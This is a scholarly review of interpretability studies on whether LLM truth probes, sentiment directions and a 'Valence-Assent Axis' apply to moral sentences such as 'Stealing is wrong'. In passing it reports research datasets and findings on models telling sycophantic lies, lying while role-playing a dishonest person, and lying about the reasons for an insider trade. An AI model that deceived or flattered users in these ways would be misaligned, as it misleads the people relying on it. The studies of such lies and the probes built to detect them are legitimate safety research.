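The probe transferred between subjects, though clearly less well when it was trained only on cities. A difference-of-means probe, with abstentions counted as "neither", scored only about 0.4 on nouns even when fitted on nouns. Two-way probes often confidently misclassified statements about invented cities as true or false. One such probe labelled 79% of these statements true in one Gemma model and 79% false in another. If moral sentences lack truth values, a two-way probe could score them high or low for no good reason.

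The directions for "true" and "false" were also nearly at right angles on average, rather than opposite. They spanned an average of 1.93 effective dimensions, where one would mean they lay on a single line and two would mean they were at right angles. Steering along the "true" direction changed the probability of correct completions more than that of random ones in 41 of 48 combinations of model and subject, so the direction usually has some effect on output.

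Distinctions present in the models' hidden states were often missing from their answers. When asked to classify statements about invented nouns, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled 94% of them "false" and almost none "neither", yet the probe scored 0.93 on nouns in the same model. Asking a model whether "Stealing is wrong" is true, false or neither may therefore be a poor way to learn how its hidden states represent the sentence.

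Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad did not test moral sentences, and their third class, for statements that are neither true nor false, is an awkward model for them. Their probe might partly be detecting unfamiliar names such as "Staakess". "Stealing" and "wrong" are common words, so a probe that relied on unfamiliarity would not label "Stealing is wrong" as neither, even if Ayer was right that it is neither true nor false.

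### Familiar claims from fiction

Fiction provides sentences that are familiar but not true of the real world. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) compared such sentences with ones about invented names. One of their fictional sentences is "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", which is correct in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. They labelled it neither true nor false because they were interested in truth about the real world.

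The researchers fitted a probe to separate true statements from all others. They then relabelled one kind of "neither" statement as true, either the sentences with invented names or the fiction, refitted the probe and checked how its classifications changed. In 16 models, relabelling the sentences with invented names moved the boundary most, especially for word definitions, while relabelling the fiction moved it less. The researchers did not test whether a probe could tell the two kinds of sentence apart.

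The probe results are less clear-cut in a revised version of the paper, *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, which covers 21 models. It counts retractions, which are factually true statements that the original probe classified as true but the refitted probe did not. Retractions stayed below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word definitions, and invented names did not always cause more retractions than fiction did.

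The difference was much larger when the researchers changed the prompt instead of the probe. They listed 100 statements of one kind, then asked the model about a statement that was actually true. The figures are the median shares of true statements about cities and words that models accepted without the list but rejected with it.

| Statements listed first | Cities | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
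| Invented names modelled on real ones | 51% | 49% |
| Invented names modelled on fictional ones | 53% | 67% |
| Fiction, correct and incorrect | 27% | 34% |
| Fiction, correct only | 17% | 29% |

This study did not include moral sentences either, and Dies and colleagues leave disputed claims for future work. But the small number of retractions is a reason for caution when fitting a probe on moral sentences, because the researchers could label fiction as true and still get a probe that classified nearly all the real truths correctly. If a probe fitted on facts together with "Stealing is wrong", labelled true, also kept its accuracy on facts, this would not show that the model represents the moral sentence as the same kind of truth.

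### Having no truth value and not knowing

A complete count would settle whether "The number of stars in the Milky Way is even" is true. If Ayer is right, "Stealing is wrong" is neither true nor false, so no amount of information could settle it. A model that represented this correctly would not assign the moral sentence the kind of uncertainty it assigns to the sentence about stars, which comes from missing information.

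The definition of "neither" in the three-way probe fits ignorance better than it fits the lack of a truth value. A model has too little support for either answer about Staakess because it has never encountered the name. If a prompt explained that Staakess was a newly founded town in Marbate, the model would have a reason to change its answer to "true". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad put statements that inherently lack a truth value in the same category as statements that a model could not have learned.

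In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) interpret the same kind of probe more explicitly. They take "true" to stand for belief, "false" for disbelief and "neither" for suspended belief, so "neither" describes the model's attitude rather than a property of the sentence. They then measure how often a belief in P survives when another claim x, which the model has not rejected, is added in the form "Given x, P". In a typical model, beliefs about cities survived 88% of these additions on average, compared with 71% for medicines and 74% for word definitions.

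For these conditional sentences, "neither" has its other meaning again. The researchers label them using a three-valued logic in which a conditional with a false condition is neither true nor false. In that logic, "Given that Oslo is in Sweden, Paris is in France" has no truth value, although a model may correctly represent where both cities are. The study therefore uses the same label for sentences the model lacks the knowledge to judge and for sentences that have no truth value.

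A test of moral sentences would need to distinguish sentences whose truth value is unknown from those that have none. Researchers could fit a probe with four classes: true, false, unknown and without a truth value. The "unknown" class could include the sentence about the stars, and the last class could include "The king of France is bald" and similar sentences in familiar words. If a model treats moral sentences as capable of being true or false, "Stealing is wrong" should fall among the true sentences and harder moral questions among the unknown ones. If it treats them as neither true nor false, as Ayer did, easy and hard cases should both fall in the last class.

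The labels are disputable, since Bertrand Russell held that "The king of France is bald" is false rather than neither true nor false. Researchers would do better to use several kinds of sentence for the "neither" class, including conditionals with false conditions and claims from fiction, and to check that a probe fitted on some kinds also identifies the others before applying it to claims about stealing.

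## Truth probes tested on moral sentences

Ying and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of truth probes on moral claims. They fitted probes on statements of fact, applied them to verdicts on people's conduct, and found that the probes separated correct verdicts from incorrect ones. "Correct" here means only that a verdict matches the label people gave the act, so what the probes detected depends on how the researchers built the moral test set.

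### Five kinds of truth

The dataset covers definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truth. For the first four kinds, Google's Gemini-3-Pro wrote true claims and then made each one false by adding "not", changing a quantity or substituting wrong information. For example, it changed "Peter Pan can fly" to "Peter Pan cannot fly". The researchers filtered the results by hand, leaving about 600 true and 600 false claims of each kind.

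The ethical set has 4,000 short items from ETHICS, a benchmark of everyday moral judgments that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021. The items describe acts, such as telling a jury the correct information, and human annotators supplied the labels. A user's message describes the act, and the model's reply is either "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong". The researchers wrote these replies into the prompt, so the model didn't choose them. The probe reads the model's hidden states over the reply. The reply makes a moral claim, but "this" refers to the act described in the user's message.

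Ying and colleagues averaged Llama-3.3-70B's hidden states at layer 33 over the reply and fitted probes to them by logistic regression. The probes had AUROCs above 0.95 on new examples of the kind they were fitted on. They also worked well on the other four kinds, so they transferred from facts to moral verdicts and vice versa. The results were similar in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

These scores are probably slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the layer and the type of probe by how well probes transferred between these same kinds of truth. Transfer could be weaker at other layers, as it was for negated facts in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

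A probe fitted on empirical facts also scored claims like "Peter Pan can fly", which is true in the story but not in the real world, above their negations. The direction therefore seems to track what is correct by some relevant standard, which for Peter Pan is a book. An error theorist could interpret the moral result the same way and say that the model has learned when "This is wrong" is correct according to ordinary morality, just as it has learned what is correct according to *Peter Pan*.

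### Acts and verdicts

A simpler explanation is that the probe detects how unpleasant the text is. Whether this could explain the results depends on how the test set pairs acts with verdicts. Suppose the set has equal numbers of acceptable and bad acts, and each act appears with both verdicts. Let a be +1 for an acceptable act and −1 for a bad one, and let v be +1 for "This is not wrong" and −1 for "This is wrong". A verdict is correct when a and v match, which makes a·v equal to +1.

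| Act | Verdict | a | v | Correct? | Score, 2a + v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I told the jury the correct information. | This is not wrong. | +1 | +1 | Yes | 3 |
| I told the jury the correct information. | This is wrong. | +1 | −1 | No | 1 |
| I told the jury a lie. | This is wrong. | −1 | −1 | Yes | −3 |
| I told the jury a lie. | This is not wrong. | −1 | +1 | No | −1 |

The last column shows the scores from a probe that responds to the pleasantness of the act and, half as strongly, to that of the verdict. One correct verdict gets the highest score and the other gets the lowest, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Other weights give the same AUROC. If the hidden state were only a sum of information about the act and information about the verdict, no linear probe could do better than chance. A probe can do better only if the hidden state also encodes whether the two match, which means that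 the model must already have compared them.

A balanced set would therefore rule out the reading that the direction only tracks good or bad feeling. It would also rule out the crudest form of Ayer's idea, in which "wrong" only adds a tone of horror. But a noncognitivist could still say that the probe detects whether the attitude in the reply fits people's usual attitude towards the act.

The paper doesn't specify whether the 4,000 items are 2,000 acts with two verdicts each or 4,000 acts with one each. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) later used the five truth sets in a format that gives every prompt a desired and an undesired completion. This would fit acts that come with both verdicts, but it doesn't establish how Ying and colleagues fitted their probes.

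Pairing each act with one verdict chosen at random would do almost as well. The worst set would pair every act only with its correct verdict and label the acceptable acts "true". The word "not" would then predict every label, so a probe could fit the set without using any information about the acts. Even with both verdicts for each act, the numbers of acceptable and wrong acts matter. If 60 of 100 acts were acceptable, "This is not wrong" would be correct 60% of the time and "This is wrong" only 40%.

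Gemini made many of the false claims in the factual sets by adding "not" to true ones, so "not" is probably more common in the false claims. A probe fitted on these sets might learn to give any sentence with "not" a lower score. This would neither help nor hurt overall on a balanced moral set, but it could raise or lower the AUROC on an unbalanced one.

Training a classifier on the wording alone, without any hidden states, can reveal such shortcuts. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports this control for Marks and Tegmark's factual datasets. After training on comparisons of numbers, the wording classifier had an accuracy of 0.49 on Spanish vocabulary, whereas the probes in the two larger LLaMA-2 models reached 0.97, so wording can't explain that transfer. But when trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than", the classifier had an accuracy of 0.00, and the probe in the 13-billion-parameter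 model reached only 0.07. In that case, the probe seems to have relied largely on wording too. The same control on the moral set would show how well the choice and arrangement of words alone predict the labels.

Balance can't rule out every alternative to truth. After "I told the jury a lie", the reply "This is wrong" is both the verdict most people would accept and the more likely continuation, so a direction for either property could sort the verdicts. A direction for assent could also sort them, if the model more readily accepts the verdicts that match the labels. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that even probes that generalise well across factual datasets may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

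The set is also too simple to test some distinctions that matter to expressivists. Every act has one of two labels, so the set includes no acts on which the right response is to have no view. A probe could classify all 4,000 items correctly without separating "permissible" from "undecided".

### When the user or the role changes

The probes did much worse when the conversation gave the model a reason to respond differently than it normally would. In the sycophancy set, the user might be an invented Stanford physics professor who believes the answer to a question is D. If Llama-3.3-70B had answered A without this information and now answered D, Ying and colleagues counted the new answer as a sycophantic lie. For comparison, they used a version in which the professor prefers A and the model keeps its answer. The model switched in only 8.5% of cases, and less often when it was initially confident.

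The model agrees with the user in both versions, but its answer differs from its earlier one in only one of them. A direction that tracks belief should separate the two versions, while one that tracks agreement with the user should not. The factual probes' AUROC of about 0.55 is close to chance, which supports the assent reading, but only weakly, because a professor's opinion is evidence and the model's belief may sometimes have changed in response. In those cases the new answer wasn't a lie, and even a perfect belief probe would not flag it as one.

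Post-training, which turns a base model into a chat assistant, seems to contribute to the problem. Probes fitted on the four non-moral kinds had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Developers also use post-training to shape how models talk about right and wrong. Comparing the base and chat versions on the ethical set would show whether post-training moves moral verdicts away from facts too.

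*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) explains the weak transfer differently, arguing that probes fitted on the full hidden state also learn features specific to one task, which interfere on the other. Restricting the probes to a smaller space shared by the lying and sycophancy tasks raised the AUROC between them to 0.83 in Google's Gemma. This is compatible with the finding that a probe trained on all domains together does well, and it means that poor transfer to a new set of moral sentences might also be a fault of the probe.

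In the expectation-inverted set, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. A true statement breaks this role, so Ying and colleagues count it as the lie. With the labels reversed, a probe that tracked literal truth would have an AUROC near 0, and a probe that tracked compliance with the role would have one near 1. Probes fitted on ordinary statements scored about 0.55, which matches neither. A probe fitted on the inverted set scored about 0.28 on the ordinary kinds of truth, as if it had partly learned literal truth with the labels reversed.

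A moral verdict from a model playing a villain could be just as hard to read. The probe might give "This is wrong" a middling score because the role disrupts the truth direction, even if the model represents the verdict clearly in some other way.

### Comparing two directions

The ordinary cosine between truth directions for different domains was close to 0 for most pairs, though we might expect probes that transfer between facts and moral verdicts to have nearly the same direction. A cosine near 0 would normally mean that two directions have little in common, and Azizian and colleagues had earlier taken such values as a sign that truth directions differ from task to task. Yet the probe fitted on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

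The ordinary cosine treats all 8,192 numbers in the hidden state alike, although the test statements hardly vary along most dimensions. Two probes can disagree completely along those dimensions and still sort the statements the same way. Ying and colleagues therefore used the Mahalanobis cosine similarity,

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √[(w_AᵀΣw_A)(w_BᵀΣw_B)]

where w_A and w_B are the two directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. The formula is the same as the one for the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the test statements.

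Suppose each hidden state consists of two uncorrelated numbers with variances of 9 and 0.01, and two probes have directions (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they look almost opposite. But their Mahalanobis cosine is (9 − 0.09)/(9 + 0.09) = 0.98. The probes differ only in the sign of their weight on the second number, which barely changes between statements, so they rank the statements in nearly the same order.

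Across pairs of datasets, a straight line through the Mahalanobis cosines accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for ordinary cosines. Three of the same researchers explained why in a later paper. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, start from the gap between a probe's average scores for the two classes, divided by the spread of scores within a class. Calling this ratio s, and assuming that the classes are equally common, widely separable and normally distributed along the probe's direction, they derive

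AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

Mahalanobis cosine ≈ s/√(4 + s²)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. With s = 0, the AUROC is 0.5 and the cosine is 0. With s = 1 they are 0.76 and 0.45, and with s = 2 they are 0.92 and 0.71. Both curves flatten as s grows, and they do so at similar rates, which is why plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line.

The linear fit held for three models, for several layers of the largest one, and for tasks unrelated to truth, such as classifying text by gender. It explained at least 93% of the variation in each of these cases, while ordinary cosines explained as little as 6%. It explained only 79% when the reference probe used the difference of means.

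This work settles a technical dispute but adds little to the evidence about moral claims. A high Mahalanobis cosine between a factual and a moral probe means that their scores rise and fall together on the test sentences, which we already knew from the good transfer. Calculating the cosine also requires a probe fitted on labelled moral sentences, so it can't replace the labels. The work does give a reason to distrust arguments that moral and factual truth must be separate because their directions are at right angles.

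### Removing directions one at a time

A probe fitted on facts can transfer perfectly to moral verdicts even if the model also has a direction that works only for morality. In the invented example below, the first number in the hidden state encodes both factual truth and the correctness of moral verdicts, the second encodes only factual truth, and the third encodes only the correctness of moral verdicts.

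| Reply | Hidden state | Score, probe fitted on facts | Score after removing the first number and refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| True factual claim | (1, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 |
| False factual claim | (−1, −1, 0) | −4 | −2 |
| Correct moral verdict | (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Incorrect moral verdict | (−1, 0, −1) | −2 | 0 |

The difference-of-means probe fitted on facts uses the direction (2, 2, 0) and sorts the moral verdicts without error. Once we remove the first number, a new probe fitted on facts can't sort the moral verdicts at all. A probe fitted on the moral verdicts themselves still could, by using the third number.

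Researchers call this kind of removal concept erasure. One method, iterative nullspace projection, fits a probe, removes its direction from every hidden state, fits another probe on what is left, and repeats. If v is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, each hidden state h becomes

h − (h·v)v

so that every statement now scores 0 along v. Ying and colleagues did this in stages. They first fitted probes on all domains together to find the directions that the domains share, removed those, and then looked for directions within each domain.

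The first shared direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on a set about insider trading, in which a model lies about its reasons for a trade. So a single direction can classify both facts and moral verdicts well. With the shared directions removed, most of the remaining directions classified their own domain well but performed close to chance on the others.

The researchers also used LEACE, which removes the information a linear probe could use to predict a chosen label while changing the hidden states as little as possible. They erased truth in one domain at a time and fitted new probes on the other domains. The new probes still separated true from false statements almost perfectly in their own domains, but they transferred to only some of the others. The researchers then estimated how much each possible group of domains has in common. The estimates were highest for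 groups of three to six domains, including one made up of ethical, definitional and logical truth.

That group is only weak support for the view, held by some moral realists, that basic moral truths resemble those of logic more than those of geography. The estimate is indirect, and it comes from a procedure that favours explanations with few groups. The three sets could also share something less interesting, such as the way they use "not".

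Moral verdicts could still be beliefs even if some directions work only for them, because factual domains also have their own directions. A cognitivist and an expressivist could both accept the mixture of shared and separate directions. The cognitivist would say that moral beliefs have a special subject, while an expressivist who adopted Schroeder's analysis could say that all judgments share one general attitude.

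### Steering with the shared direction

To meet Herrmann and Levinstein's use criterion, a direction must also affect the model's output. Ying and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured how much steering changed the ratio of the two answers' probabilities.

Steering along directions specific to one domain improved the ratio by about 5% on average, mainly by making the wrong answers less likely. Steering along the general direction made the ratio about 7% worse. Both effects were larger, around 10%, on questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer. Steering mostly changed the model's confidence and didn't reliably turn wrong answers into right ones.

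The researchers suggest that the general direction performed badly because it mixes factual truth with features related to sycophancy. They also say it might be just a sum of narrower directions, and that only the narrower ones affect the output. This matters here because the general direction is the one that covers both moral claims and facts. It can separate true statements from false ones, but on this evidence the model doesn't use it to answer factual questions, and the experiment didn't include moral questions.

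Bhattarai and Alhanai tested steering on the five truth sets and 33 datasets about personas and safety. In six chat models, steering worked better on datasets whose two classes were more cleanly separated, with a correlation of 0.76. If this holds within the ethical set, moral verdicts should be fairly easy to steer. But the study measures how far steering moves a model towards the desired reply, and a direction for approval or agreement could do that just as well as a direction for truth.

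A more informative experiment would steer the model along a direction fitted only on factual statements and check its verdicts on both good and bad acts. If the direction represents truth, pushing towards "false" while the model reads each verdict should make it more likely to reject both "This is wrong" after a lie and "This is not wrong" after an honest answer. If the direction represents disapproval, the same push should make the model more likely to reject one verdict and accept the other.

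### Harmful and safe statements

In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) started from Burns, Ye and colleagues' method, which uses no labels and looks for a probe whose probabilities for opposite answers sum to one. They applied it to pairs of harmful and safe statements, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields", and added "Yes" or "No" to each statement.

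This gives four probabilities for every pair. Let a and b be the probe's values for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and c and d its values for the harmful statement with "Yes" and "No". A consistent model that accepts the safe statement should have high values for a and d and low values for b and c. The researchers measure this in two ways:

Polar consistency = ½[(a − d)² + (b − c)²] × S

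Contradiction index = ac + bd

S is +1 if a − c and d − b have the same sign, and −1 if they have opposite signs. Despite its name, polar consistency is best when it is slightly above 0. The contradiction index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. The first three rows below are the researchers' simulated cases, and the last row follows from the formulas.

| Pattern | a | b | c | d | Polar consistency | Contradiction index |
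|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Accepts the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Accepts both | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| No preference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |

The first two rows have almost the same results, so these measures show whether a model is consistent but not which claims it accepts. The unsupervised method can't determine this either, because swapping "true" and "false" throughout leaves its loss unchanged if every pair of probabilities adds up to one. Researchers need outside information, such as labels for a few statements, to decide which end of the direction means acceptance.

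One of the datasets has 1,250 statements in pairs that differ only by "not". The negated statement is safe in some pairs and harmful in others. "Not" appears in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones, so a classifier that used only this word would be right about 53% of the time. The dataset comes close to the balanced design for acts and verdicts, because neither "not" nor the rest of the sentence is enough to predict the label.

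As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed polar consistency by 0.274 and the contradiction index by 0.322 on average. Switching between negated and freely reworded pairs changed them by only 0.030 and 0.073. The measures thus depend on the meaning of "not" and are fairly stable under rewording, at least in the layers that separated the statements well enough to be included.

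Across 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters, the researchers looked for layers where the probe correctly classified at least 75% of the safe and harmful statements. In models with 2 billion parameters or more, 28% of layers met this threshold, compared with 1.6% in smaller models. Models trained to follow instructions separated the statements better and contradicted themselves less.

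The study often tests factual truth more than moral judgment. For example, "Women are too emotional to lead" is harmful, but it is a false descriptive claim. A probe could classify it correctly by tracking only factual truth, or by tracking what chat models learn not to say. Pairs such as "It is wrong to deny women promotion" and "It is not wrong to deny women promotion" would test moral claims more directly.

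In the larger models, even layers with at least 75% accuracy seem to have produced low-confidence predictions. Their median contradiction index was 0.41, much closer to the 0.50 of a probe that gives both answers equal probability than to the 0.17 of a confident one. If the four probabilities were symmetrical, an index of 0.41 would mean probabilities of about 0.71 for statements the probe classifies as true and 0.29 for those it classifies as false.

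## Truth, sentiment and assent

A direction that sorts moral sentences might track truth, sentiment or the model's assent. Sentiment here means valence, or how good or bad a sentence represents something as being. Assent means accepting a statement, whatever its subject. The three often coincide, but not always. For example, if Ben is well informed but believes the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, he assents to a false statement.

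| Statement | Truth | Sentiment | Ben's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sinking of the *Titanic* killed more than a thousand people. | True | Negative | Accepts |
| Everyone aboard the *Titanic* survived. | False | Positive | Rejects |
| The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. | False | Neutral | Accepts |
| Stealing is wrong. | Disputed | Negative | Accepts |

A direction that tracked sentiment would give "Stealing is wrong" a low score, as it would the statement about the deaths on the *Titanic*. One that tracked Ben's assent would give it a high score, as it would the myth about the Great Wall.

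### A direction for sentiment

Marks and Tegmark described truth directions in 2023. That same year, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues reported a sentiment direction in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. Across a range of models and tasks, a single direction captured most of the difference between positive and negative text.

To test whether the models used this direction, the researchers ablated it by removing each hidden state's component along it. They then had a model classify sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film reviews, as positive or negative. The model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. For example, an accuracy of 90% would fall to about 60%.

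Removing the direction at commas alone caused nearly half of this loss. Models seem to gather information about sentiment at punctuation, much as they gather information about a statement's truth at its full stop. A probe that reads the full stop after "Stealing is wrong" could therefore pick up either sentiment or truth.

Later work suggests that sentiment is not confined to one direction. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) removed a valence direction from the hidden states of Qwen3-4B and trained a new probe on what was left. The AUROC for sentiment fell only from 0.909 to 0.907. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a model may rely heavily on one direction even if a new probe can find the same information elsewhere. In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) found that models process negative outcomes in early layers and positive ones mostly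 in middle to late layers. A test of moral sentences at a single layer might therefore detect condemnation better than praise, or the reverse.

### The Valence-Assent Axis

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, argue that "what is good" and "what is true" share one dimension inside language models. They found it with principal component analysis, whose first component is the direction along which a set of points is most spread out. The method uses no labels, so the first component reflects whatever differs most among the inputs, which could be their truth, their length or the answer they call for.

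The researchers gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 175 value statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", on 40 topics. In one prompt, they asked the model to answer A if it supported the statement and B if it opposed it. In another, they asked for a rating from 0 (complete opposition) to 9 (complete support). To find the axis, they used 134 of the statements, chosen so that the model supported about half. They read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer.

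At layer 28, the first component accounted for 26.3% of the variation in the hidden states. A statement's position along it correlated at 0.892 with the model's choice, while no other component's correlation reached 0.3. The researchers chose this layer because the first components from the two answer formats were most alike there, with a correlation of 0.761.

Lu and colleagues then found two more axes in the same way. For valence, the model classified words such as "gain" and "loss" as positive or negative. For truth, it classified 100 claims about the alphabet, such as "'a' comes before 'b'", as right or wrong. Scores along the value axis had a correlation of 0.964 with scores along the valence axis across the words, and 0.995 with scores along the truth axis across the claims about letters. A similar test with sums gave 0.988. They named the shared dimension the Valence-Assent Axis.

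Steering along the value axis also affected other tasks. Pushing the model towards "support" made it more likely to classify news headlines as positive. In another task, the prompt contained only a row of X's and two words to choose from. The same push made the model favour words such as "correct" over "incorrect" but had no clear effect on its choice between neutral words such as "apple" and "banana".

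The researchers also asked the model to explain its reasoning before answering. When they pushed it towards "no" on the question "Are toads frogs?", its explanation focused on how toads and frogs differ. When they pushed it towards "yes", it mentioned that toads belong to the same biological group. When they pushed a larger Qwen model towards "right" on the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, it wrote that *i* comes before *h*.

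Lu and colleagues call this the subordination of reasoning, but the reasoning did not always follow the verdict. Under a strong push, Qwen2.5-14B sometimes explained correctly that "house" comes first and then answered "right" anyway. In the alphabet task, these contradictions increased almost as quickly as false explanations that matched the answer. So the axis controls the verdict more reliably than the reasoning.

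An open-ended task gave a similar result. The researchers asked the model to evaluate 30 contentious statements critically and finish with a one-sentence conclusion. Steering changed the conclusions more than the reasoning. Under the strongest steering towards opposition, 66.7% of the arguments were still sound, compared with 36.7% under the strongest steering towards support. Some of this gap probably comes from the choice of statements, since eight of the 30 were conspiracy theories or pseudoscience, which are hard to support with sound arguments.

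The main effects appeared in all eight chat models tested, which had 3 to 72 billion parameters. Steering along the value axis changed both value judgments and the classification of headlines. Pushing against the correct answer to factual questions produced more explanations that were false but consistent with the answer. Five of the eight are Qwen models, so the replication is less varied than it would be with eight unrelated models.

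### Similar scores from different axes

The value axis and the truth axis could be quite different directions even with a correlation of 0.995, because this correlation, like the Mahalanobis cosine, compares the scores that the two directions give to the same hidden states. When Lu and colleagues compared the axes themselves in Qwen2.5-14B, the value axis had a correlation of 0.556 with the valence axis and 0.640 with the truth axis.

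Across the eight models, the similarity between the axes ranged from 0.327 to 0.684 for valence and from 0.382 to 0.804 for truth. This is substantial overlap, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to 0. In Qwen2.5-14B, changing the answer format for the same value statements reduced the similarity to 0.761, which is not much higher than the 0.640 for a completely different subject. The results are good evidence that the axes have something in common, but not that they are identical, and Lu and colleagues accept that the shared axis differs from the axis for each task.

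### The answer about to come

The axes may all reflect the answer that the model is about to give. Each axis comes from hidden states just before the model answers prompts that ask for a verdict. About half of the value statements led to A and half to B, so the coming answer was probably one of the largest differences among the hidden states, and principal component analysis picks out large differences.

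Swapping the answer codes, which Lu and colleagues kept fixed, would help to test this. Researchers could let A mean "support" in half of the prompts and "oppose" in the other half.

| Task | Favourable answer | Unfavourable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Value statements, choice | A (support) | B (oppose) |
| Value statements, rating | 9 | 0 |
| News headlines, choice | M (positive) | N (negative) |
| News headlines, rating | 9 | 0 |
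| Valence of words | Positive | Negative |
| Order of letters | Right | Wrong |

The variety of tasks rules out the simplest explanations. The letter A can't explain the effect on headlines, because the answers there were M and N, and a preference for the option named first can't explain the ratings, because those prompts mention the unfavourable end first. The researchers also varied the order of the options when the model chose between two words. But the same end of the axis always goes with the favourable answer, so the axis could represent a general "yes" or "no".

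The claims about letters are a useful check because some models often got them wrong. Lu and colleagues measured how well scores along the axis predicted each model's own answers and how well they predicted the truth. The table shows results for five of the eight models.

| Model | Accuracy of answers | AUROC for the model's answers | AUROC for the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 1.000 | 0.706 |
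| Mistral-7B | 0.51 | 1.000 | 0.887 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.969 | 0.748 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.92 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.78 | 0.938 | 0.999 |

In seven of the eight models, the axis predicted the model's answers better than it predicted the truth. Qwen2.5-14B, the model behind the correlation of 0.995, was right so often that its answers and the truth almost coincided. The exception was Qwen2.5-72B, the largest model, where the axis separated true claims from false ones almost perfectly even though 22% of the answers were wrong. In some models, the axis may therefore represent more than the answer the model is about to give.

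This ambiguity affects truth probes in general. Jayabahu (2026) points out in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that if truth and the expected answer coincide in every example used to fit a probe, those examples can't show which of the two the probe reads. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes a probe fitted on a model's first answer in a conversation and then left unchanged while the user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output moved with the answer the model kept.

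Asking a model whether a simple fact is correct changes the truth direction. At some layers, probes fitted on facts presented without a question did much worse once a question was added. But Poulis and colleagues found that differently worded questions led to closely aligned directions, even when one asked for "True" or "False" and another for "Yes" or "No". Being asked to judge a statement therefore seems to matter more than how the question is worded.

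Answer formats can strongly affect models' moral judgments. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gave ten frontier models a set of moral dilemmas. A model that says yes to "do you approve?" should say no to "do you oppose?". Huang varied the question, the order of the options and their labels, and measured the inconsistency from each on a scale from −1 to 1.

With its thinking mode off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an overall bias of −0.91, of which −0.70 came from a preference for the word "no" and −0.21 from a preference for the option printed last. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and balanced their meaning and order, the model showed almost no preference for either verdict. GPT-5.6-Luna, with its reasoning effort set to none, had an overall bias close to 0, but with neutral labels it had a preference of 0.42 for the affirmative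 verdict, whether that meant approving or opposing. Huang measured only the models' answers, but an axis read from hidden states just before the answer could reflect any of these tendencies.

### Is there valence in the axis?

If the axis represents assent, it is less clear that it also represents valence. The value statements already measured assent, because the model had to say whether it supported each one. Supporting a statement is different from representing its subject as good. For example, someone who supports "Unpaid internships should be banned" does so because they think badly of unpaid internships. The link between value statements and the alphabet could therefore be between two kinds of assent.

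The evidence for valence comes from the words and headlines, and the words are the weaker evidence. The word list includes pairs such as "happy" and "sad" or "healthy" and "unhealthy", but also "true" and "false", "correct" and "incorrect", and "support" and "oppose". An axis for assent would plausibly favour the first word in each of these last three pairs, and the reported steering effect combines all the pairs. Separate results for "happy" and "healthy" would be more informative. The headlines are better evidence because calling a headline positive is different from agreeing with it, although "positive" may still act as a kind of "yes".

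Other work gives some reason to expect a connection. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) cites a study by Sun and colleagues, who found that steering Llama and Qwen models along axes for valence and emotional intensity changed how often they refused requests and how sycophantic they were. Conversely, *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) found that the tone of models' responses to news headlines depended on whether the headlines were labeled true or false. However, two properties can influence each other without sharing a direction.

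Lu and colleagues describe the axis as a control signal for assent. They predict that it will have little influence on questions such as "3 + 8 = ?", where the answer is a number rather than acceptance or rejection. Testing this prediction would be a simple way to distinguish an effect on assent from a broader effect on factual answers.

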